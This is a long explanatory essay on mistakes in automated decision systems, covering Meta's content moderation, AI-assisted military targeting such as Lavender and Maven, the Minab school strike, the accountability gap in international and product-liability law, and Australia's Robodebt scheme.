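In January 2025 Meta announced that it had been removing too much content. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, though this estimate suited a company that wanted to remove less. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, stopped using software to search for less serious violations and relied on user reports instead, and raised the confidence threshold for removing a post.

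Meta later reported that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half by the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic posts rose by roughly a third or more, from 0.06 or 0.07 per cent of views on Facebook to about 0.09 per cent. Wrongful bans have clearly continued since Meta relaxed its rules on speech, perhaps because many of them come from separate systems meant to detect bots, scams or child abuse.

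Critics who say platforms remove too much think the mistakes fall mainly on particular groups. Belzig (2026), in *Zunehmende Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen*, argues that progressive content especially is disappearing and that European law offers too little protection. Enarsson describes software that misread the way drag queens talk and classified trans people's posts as adult content. But a 2021 survey by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, which Enarsson cites, found that conservative users in the United States also reported more removals than others. Lists of banned accounts can't show whether a platform favours one side, because campaigners collect cases from people they know. A fair test would compare ban rates for accounts that behave similarly but have different politics, using data that only the platforms have.

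The evidence of under-enforcement is at least as strong. Much of the hate speech in the disputes brought by digiQ, a Slovak association, had got past the platforms' filters or had never been assessed. The Centre overturned 84 per cent of the decisions it reviewed. Hughes blames weak attention to context, too little expertise in some languages, and users who evade detection by replacing letters in slurs with symbols.

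On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of such advertisements, seen billions of times in the EU. Meta can still reply. Reuters had reported in November 2025, from internal documents, that Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. By the threshold formula given earlier, that treats banning an honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as missing a fraudster. Meta called the documents a selective view of its work. Because advertisers pay Meta and ordinary users don't, a regulator should ask whether Meta requires the same certainty before acting against a podcast in Berlin.

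People who complain about over-removal and people who complain about under-enforcement can both be right, because a platform with a poor classifier makes both mistakes in large numbers. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reviewers who read Slovak, or who know how drag queens talk, would reduce both. Platforms should publish both error rates for each language, based on random samples checked by an outside auditor, so that regulators can see where the companies have saved money on moderation.

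## Checking machine-proposed targets and investigating a wrongful strike

Someone whose Instagram account is removed can see that it has gone and may find a complaint form, but an armed force tells no outsider when it lists a person or a building as a military target. It has good reason for secrecy, since a fighter who got notice would leave, but the secrecy also prevents people who know the place from correcting a mistake before the attack. Afterwards the force classifies the records, survivors have no right of appeal, and the attacker usually investigates itself. A court can release someone it wrongly jailed, but no later review can undo a strike, so the most important checks have to come before the attack.

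### What the law asks of the person deciding

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan or approve an attack, whatever software they use. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of an American strike on an Iranian school, explains the main duties.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so its use ten years ago isn't enough. An attacker in doubt about a place such as a school must presume that it is civilian, and a similar presumption protects people.

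Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The test is only as reliable as that estimate. If the file lists a building as an empty barracks, almost any attack on it will look proportionate.

Software affects the duty to take precautions more than any other duty. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so the law requires more of a headquarters planning an attack on a fixed site than of soldiers under fire.

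None of these rules specifies how sure a commander must be. A score of 90 per cent therefore doesn't make an attack lawful, and the commander still has to explain why no further check was feasible.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, although American rules separately require legal reviews of new weapons. Software that only suggests targets can go unreviewed because officials can say it isn't a weapon. That interpretation seems too narrow, since a program that changes how an army picks a thousand targets surely changes its method of warfare.

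American policy has a similar gap. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, says that weapons with autonomous functions must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and its strictest reviews apply to weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. A program that leaves the order to an officer mostly falls outside them. In 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "any lawful use" of its model Claude, and Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

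### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to list suspected fighters in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

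The proxy for "combatant" was resemblance to known members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, listed useful features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. People displaced by war also often change phones and addresses. One officer complained that the training data applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers. As with re-arrest scores, testing the model against the same labels wouldn't reveal this mistake.

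The Gospel is a separate program that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The army has acknowledged using it to produce targets quickly, and says that an analyst checks the recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that it produced 100 targets a day in 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. Outsiders know little about its proxy for "military objective", but +972 reported that it proposed the homes of suspected militants. It matters whether fighters are in a flat or use it for military purposes, because its owner's membership of Hamas doesn't make it a military objective.

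The army denied the main claims about Lavender. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, that the program was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 talk in which a Unit 8200 officer described using machine learning to find Hamas commanders by comparing people with known members. The talk makes the first part of the denial hard to accept as worded, but it doesn't confirm the figures or show how carefully officers checked the results.

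### What "10 per cent error" can mean

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had identified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to treat Lavender's list much like an order.

The 10 per cent figure almost certainly means that one in ten of the people Lavender flagged was not a militant, which on a list of 37,000 would be 3,700 people. It can't mean that Lavender flagged 10 per cent of civilians, because Gaza had more than 2 million people and the list would have had over 200,000 names.

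Even that is a rough estimate. If the sample had 300 names, the true rate could be from about 7 to 14 per cent because of sampling error. The staff also checked the names against the army's own intelligence, so they would have missed anyone wrongly listed as a militant in both the army's files and the program's output. The sources said the length of the list depended on where the army set the threshold. A lower threshold would normally bring in more mistakes, and nobody outside the army knows which threshold the army used for the sample.

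The figure also does not measure the share of civilians among the dead. If an army attacked 100 people from a list that was 90 per cent accurate in their homes, and each strike also killed four relatives or neighbours, 90 of the 500 dead, or 18 per cent, would be militants. The sources said that early in the war the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

They also said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check might reveal that a phone had passed to someone's wife, but not that a male teacher shared a militant's name. Kahn and colleagues' doubts are reasonable while these reports rest on anonymous testimony. The army could settle how long the checks took by letting an independent investigator read the time stamps.

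### What Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use software to review drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Its main product today is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. According to CSIS, a Washington research organisation, the system puts feeds from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals onto one map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was connecting 179 data sources to it in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

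In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

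The role of Claude, the language model inside the system, is less certain. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises other outlets' coverage, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may describe the same work, since a "point of interest" can become a target once an officer accepts it.

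Maven's proxy for moving objects such as vehicles is resemblance to labelled images, while its proxy for fixed sites is largely what an intelligence database records about them. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The models have probably improved since, but even a perfect score would show only that Maven can identify what an object is, not whether it is a legitimate target.

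An attack in Syria in 2019 shows why that isn't enough. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm workers and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they had been driving home from an olive press. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software found a real vehicle, and somebody made the much larger inference that the people in it were fighters.

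### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The mistakes that led to the strike began about ten years earlier.

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 somebody fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed it as part of the base. The Decoder reports that the main database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

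In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who develop targets didn't know the building was a school.

The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff most likely to question a target, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth slashed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had created in late 2022. It cites Wes Bryant, who used to work there, as saying that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI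 for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that the department cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent overall and the team at Central Command from ten people to one.

In the last days of February, commanders ordered an extensive opening assault. Maven let staff assemble and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site. According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, databases carried warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date, and senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting,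 in which staff check the underlying intelligence. It isn't clear whether anyone ordered this vetting.

At about 9.40 on the morning of the attack, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began asking parents by phone to collect their children. One father collected his 10-year-old son, left for the supermarket and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. Accounts differ on the number of missiles. Just Security describes three in quick succession, with the second hitting a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils. Bloomberg counted two that hit the school and its grounds, and the Associated Press couldn't establish how many hit the school itself.

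Lack of time is a poor excuse for this mistake. Checking each of 1,000 targets for fifteen minutes would take 250 hours, which 42 people could finish in a six-hour day. The base had been on file for years, and a current satellite photograph would have shown the playground. According to Just Security, relying on such old data is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

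### Whether to blame people or software

The earliest reports blamed people. In March, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources, including former military officials, who said that the base would have been on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again a day or two before the attack. At the time, AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that software would probably not have made this error, because a simple internet search turned up the school.

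In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry blamed the strike on old intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information, but it didn't. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed.

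The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People made the wrong entry, and software carried it into a list that other people trusted too much. The later account deserves somewhat more weight because its sources had taken part in the inquiry, while the March reports came out before investigators had finished. Both still rely on unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect a colleague, a programme or a contractor. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance on the software, because people also made the final decision in the experiments on automation bias.

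If CNN's report is right that the databases flagged the data as old and commanders went ahead anyway, any failure by Maven to warn them mattered less than Bloomberg's sources suggest. The warnings may never have reached Maven's screens, in which case the designers and whoever connected the databases have the most to explain. If the warnings did appear there and an officer dismissed them, the commanders do. A log of what the screens displayed would settle which happened.

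### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

Within a week, the military knew from the first two stages of a standard damage assessment that it had probably hit the school. NPR reported on 12 March that a formal investigation had begun (Michigan Public, 2026). A general from outside Central Command led it, which is better than letting the command investigate itself. But the general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. The command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)), but the command had still not published the findings in late October.

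The evidence is also incomplete. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a notable strike. An American official answered that the investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. The official may be right, but that doesn't explain why two dozen senators who asked for an unclassified account hadn't received one.

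The Pentagon has been quicker before, taking responsibility in less than a month for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. In a report required by Congress, it has also accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars, a group in London that records civilian harm, had documented that bombing campaign strike by strike. A military that investigates itself can therefore admit harm, perhaps more often when outsiders have already documented much of it.

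In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray and concluded that the attackers had intentionally targeted the school building. This is consistent with the outdated-database explanation, because an officer can aim at a building while wrongly believing that it is a barracks. The mission's standard of proof is also lower than a criminal court's, and its finding doesn't establish that any individual had the intent or knowledge required for a conviction. The investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In Bovens's terms, the mission could pass judgment on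 the United States without being able to make it explain its conduct.

Even the number of dead is uncertain, because the blast left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet that day, and families feared punishment for talking to foreigners. Doctors estimated at least 108 bodies on the day and thought the true number was higher. Iranian state media reported about 150 and then 168, while Minab's prosecutor later gave 156. Airwars spent months matching names from public sources and identified 157 people, 123 of them children, with a possible total of up to 168. Its figure is the most useful because other people can check the names. Iran also used the dead for propaganda, which is a reason to check its figures but not to doubt that the children died.

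Outsiders still don't know what the inquiry found, how many missiles hit the school, who approved the target, or what Maven displayed. The military has records that could show much of this. President Trump, who first blamed Iran, has said he doesn't think anybody will ever be able to say what happened.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike can't show whether such software generally makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. In November 2026 Shabibi, writing for Airwars in partnership with The Intercept, examined that question by looking at Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The figures below cover the two years on either side of that date and come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

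| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The added strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the other 19 came from a higher average death toll per strike.

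*Back Again* (2023) explains that Airwars compiles its Somali records from local and American news, military statements, other organisations' research, official answers to information requests and Somali posts on Twitter. This lets Airwars record deaths that the military denies. But it can miss strikes in places with few witnesses, and its count may rise just because more people are reporting.

The comparison can't show that Maven caused the rise. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump removed a requirement for near certainty that strikes in parts of Somalia would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks.

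The timing favours the change of rules as the explanation, at least at first. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes between the change and the end of 2017, and 47 in 2018. Both work out at just under four a month, so the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived. The pace then jumped, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019, and neither the new rules nor the new software obviously explains that increase.

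Shabibi's conclusion, that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm, is more modest than the headline figures. It is fair, but the data couldn't have shown a small reduction even if there had been one. A better study would compare strikes made under the same rules with and without Maven, and only the Pentagon has the records for that.

### The case that software could protect civilians

The mistake in Minab is a good argument for some kinds of automation. Evidence that the building was a school was available in an unconnected tool, on public maps and in Iranian business listings. A person has to think of checking those sources, but a program could compare every entry on a target list with current images and maps each night and send the mismatches to an analyst. Targeting experts have proposed this since the strike, according to The Decoder. Software can check hundreds of buildings without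 fatigue, and it can also show where civilians are alongside the military picture.

Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can still have terrible accidents while causing fewer deaths overall. But a safer car doesn't usually make people drive ten times as far. Suppose analysts can prepare 100 targets and get 2 per cent wrong, while software lets them prepare 1,000 and get only 1 per cent wrong. The error rate halves, but wrongful strikes rise from two to ten. Defenders could reply that a faster campaign may end the war sooner, or that the force would have struck 1,000 places anyway with worse information. Either could be true in a particular war, so anyone who claims that the software saves lives should state how many strikes there would have been without it.

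A military could test the protective version without hurting anyone. It could take a target database from several years ago, add buildings that have since become schools or clinics, and see how many the software flags. It should also count false alarms, because officers will soon ignore a program that flags every barracks with a football pitch. Palantir's new feature would be an obvious candidate. The protective case is plausible but will remain unproven until someone publishes results.

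### What Geneva decided

Diplomats have spent years discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. More than 100 countries had been pushing for a new law, but the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block it.

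The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying The Guardian, emphasises Russia's part, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes the outcome similarly. The conference agreed that a group of experts will keep drafting a text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026).

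Even a strong treaty might not have covered the software described here. The definition under discussion applies only when one system both selects a target and strikes it, and Maven leaves the strike to an officer. Lavender, as +972 described it, would fall outside the definition for the same reason. Negotiators could close this gap by adding a duty to keep records whenever software proposes a target. This duty would not restrict any weapon, so it might meet less resistance.

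### Records an investigator would need

An investigator can't reconstruct a targeting decision from a database that has changed since. The force therefore has to save the records behind every decision automatically when it is made, whether or not anyone later questions it.

1. **The history of the entry.** Every version of the target's file, with who wrote it, when, from which images, and how old those images were. The search should include tools that nobody connected to the main database, since that is where the note about Minab was.
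2. **What the software did.** The version in use, the data it drew on, any score or rank it gave the target, the threshold, and every warning. A copy of the screen as the officer saw it would be best.
3. **What people did with it.** Who opened the file, for how long, what else they looked at, and whether anyone objected. This would test the claim about 20 seconds directly.
4. **The legal and civilian checks.** The estimate of civilian harm, the lawyer's advice, the date of the no-strike list, and whether anyone ordered target vetting or skipped it.
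5. **The approval and the pressure behind it.** The name of the approving officer, the time, and any orders about how many targets staff had to produce.
6. **The attack itself.** Launch times, aim points, the number of missiles, and any video. For Minab, these would show whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles after the first one hit.
7. **Comparable cases.** Targets that staff rejected, and strikes made without the software. One file can show what went wrong once, but an investigator needs these to estimate how often it goes wrong and whether the software helps.
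8. **What happened afterwards.** Every stage of damage assessment, messages from survivors or aid groups, and the names of the dead with the evidence for each.

Much of this has to stay secret during a war. The force could still publish a daily cryptographic commitment to its logs, like the one Kroll and colleagues proposed for government rules, so that a later inquiry could confirm that nobody had changed the logs since the strike. A commitment can reveal that a file is missing but can't restore it, so the force should also lodge a copy of the logs with an inspector outside the chain of command.

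## Deciding who answers for a harm

An investigator can learn from good logs who approved a strike or accepted a wrong arrest record, but not whether that person deserves the blame or whether someone else should answer for putting them in that position. Some philosophers think that when software learns from data, sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm it causes.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. The argument runs roughly as follows:

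1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system takes its rules from data, so its makers can't foresee what it will do and its users can't control it.
3. The system itself isn't the kind of thing that anyone can sensibly blame.
4. So when a learning system does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who launched it never ordered that attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

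The premise about foresight and control is the weak one. Developers can't foresee every output, but blame rarely requires that. A haulage firm that sends out exhausted drivers can be blamed for a crash even if it didn't know which driver would crash. Likewise, an agency whose tests show that its tool will wrongly flag 200 prisoners a year can foresee the harm without knowing which prisoners will be flagged. The argument is still strong when a system fails in a way that careful testing gave no sign of, but there are far fewer such cases.

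Johannes Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim about control, arguing that a commander who decides whether to send an autonomous weapon has some control over whether it does harm, even without steering it. Sven Nyholm (2018) similarly treats people and machines as collaborators, in which people supervise, set the goals and can change or stop the system. Both replies work for people who actually have these powers. Louisiana's parole board doesn't, because it is bound by a score it didn't choose. By the same reasoning, responsibility in that case would lie with the legislature and the corrections department.

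Repurposing a system is also a decision to deploy it. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later repurposed it for targeting (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025, *Designing Lawful Military AI*). People who put software to an untested use can't blame its makers for failing to foresee the result.

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". A navy can remove a captain whose ship collides while she is asleep, because it has decided that command carries responsibility for how the crew behaves. Filler also separates traceability, a record of how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the output. The argument is persuasive about missing logs and unsigned orders, but it seems too strong as a claim about every gap. A navy that removes a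 blameless captain has found someone to bear a consequence without showing that she did anything wrong.

Other philosophers doubt that the gap is such a threat. Daniel Tigard (2021) argues that responsibility takes several forms and that people's ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Someone can owe an explanation, for example, without deserving punishment. Peter Königs (2022) asks defenders of the gap to specify when it arises and why it would matter. Strict liability supports both positions to some extent, since it can compensate victims and push manufacturers to be careful without a finding of blame. But compensation doesn't give a family the admission of wrongdoing it may want.

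John Danaher (2022) thinks some responsibility gaps may be welcome. When every option wrongs somebody, as when a hospital has two patients and one ventilator, leaving the choice to a machine could spare a doctor a heavy moral burden. That is plausible where people have agreed on the rule in advance and each option is defensible, but it is a poor excuse for a parole error that someone could have prevented by checking a file. Even the hospital would have to explain its rule, so someone can still be answerable for a decision when nobody is to blame for it.

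### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", by which they mean enough control over an autonomous system for people to be responsible for it.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. A parole score that leaves out everything a prisoner has done in prison fails this condition if the board cares about reform. A targeting system that can't detect that a barracks has become a school also fails, even if an officer approves every strike.

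**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An organisation can't meet this requirement just by naming someone on a form, because the named person must have that understanding. It would also be unfair to give someone this role without any power over the system.

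These conditions are easier to state than to test during an operation. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes more practical tests. They largely match what any human reviewer needs, which is to understand the recommendation, have time to assess it and be free to reject it. An army could check all of these in an exercise, but governments haven't agreed on a standard. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, but Australia did not.

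### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame and so protects the reputation of a complex system they had little control over. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. A co-pilot then pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. When the measured speed fell very low, the software treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. The warning sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action appeared to cause the stall. The crew had little practice flying by hand at that height, partly because the automation normally flew the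 plane. Much of the public discussion nevertheless focused on pilot error.

The pilots did make a serious mistake, and Elish's idea is consistent with that. It gives investigators a reason to keep looking after they have found the mistake. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, sees the same tendency in some accidents with self-driving cars, and worries that courts may place too much responsibility on the operators of military AI.

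One test is to imagine other competent people doing the same job with the same screen, workload and orders. If most of them would have made the same mistake, the people who designed the job are more responsible for the harm than the person doing it.

### Legal routes after a wrongful strike

International law makes a state responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, whichever officer or program made the mistake. The state owes reparation if that conduct broke its obligations. A victim therefore doesn't need to work out which of the many people involved was at fault, the difficulty Nissenbaum calls the problem of "many hands". Lawyers disagree, however, about whether a reasonable mistake over a target breaks the law.

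The route usually fails because it is hard to get a case heard. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 it held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity from lawsuits in Italian courts, even over Nazi war crimes. The Minab families would have similar trouble suing the United States in Iran and collecting any damages.

Under Additional Protocol I, command responsibility applies to individual superiors who knew, or had information from which they should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who failed to do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. Software isn't a subordinate, and if the officer who approved its recommendation made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the superior to have prevented.

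Armies can set their own standards in the meantime, but The Cove reports that published Australian doctrine doesn't yet include a standard for commanders who use AI recommendations. In the article's hypothetical example, a commander has 90 seconds to approve a target from an ally's model and has to ask over the radio whose standard applies.

Criminal liability also depends on intent. The International Criminal Court's statute covers "intentionally directing" an attack against civilians, and an officer who sincerely believes that a man on a list is a fighter seems to lack that intent. If an officer approves 100 names from a list known to be 90 per cent accurate, each name is probably right. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The officer can therefore be practically certain of attacking some civilians, but a prosecutor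 would normally have to prove intent for a particular attack.

Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, would be a better standard for this case. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but it's disputed whether the International Criminal Court's statute does. Bo expects the law to put more weight on knowledge and risk, and on failures to supervise. It may still be hard to prove that a programmer's choice caused a strike years later. As of 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an AI targeting system.

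The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that soldiers have always made honest mistakes that nobody prosecutes, so AI creates a problem only if it widens the existing accountability gap. Bo replies that states shouldn't accept that gap as inevitable, and that human and machine errors are hard to compare when each helps cause the other. Heller's comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to ban a weapon, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should answer for a strike that has already happened.

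### Legal routes after a wrong score

The immunity that stops defendants from suing American judges for damages generally also covers parole board members' release decisions. Legislators can't be sued for passing a bad law. Other officials usually have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. Some of this protection is justified, because a board member who feared lawsuits from victims' families might never release anyone. Courts can still order a new parole hearing, but that doesn't compensate the prisoner for lost years.

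The vendor is in theory a more promising defendant, but software contracts often cap its liability and disclaim responsibility for the customer's decisions. The prisoner isn't a party to the contract and may have no right to enforce it. A claim outside the contract can also fail. Christian Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a man whom New Jersey had released before trial was charged with killing her son. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the assessment wasn't a "product" under the state's product liability law, because it wasn't a tangible, commercially distributed item.

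European Union Directive 2024/2853 removes that obstacle for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude this liability.

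The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't compensate lost liberty, discrimination or a deleted account in themselves. A wrongly detained person could claim for diagnosed depression but not for the detention itself. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. The defence could bring back part of the responsibility gap for AI that behaves in surprising ways.

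### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far a country can pursue these questions. From 2015 to 2019, the government averaged people's annual income from tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. If the figures differed, people had to explain why or face a debt.

An accurate annual income figure can be a very poor proxy for fortnightly income. Suppose Mia claims benefits for 13 fortnights while she has no work, then earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she correctly reported nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The government would say it had overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes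 nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging suits students especially badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach recorded that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion of debts against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government kept pursuing debts even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt.

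Robodebt used no learning system and its arithmetic was easy to understand, so it doesn't directly test Matthias's argument. It does show that an institution can lose track of who is responsible even without AI.

#### How investigators traced it

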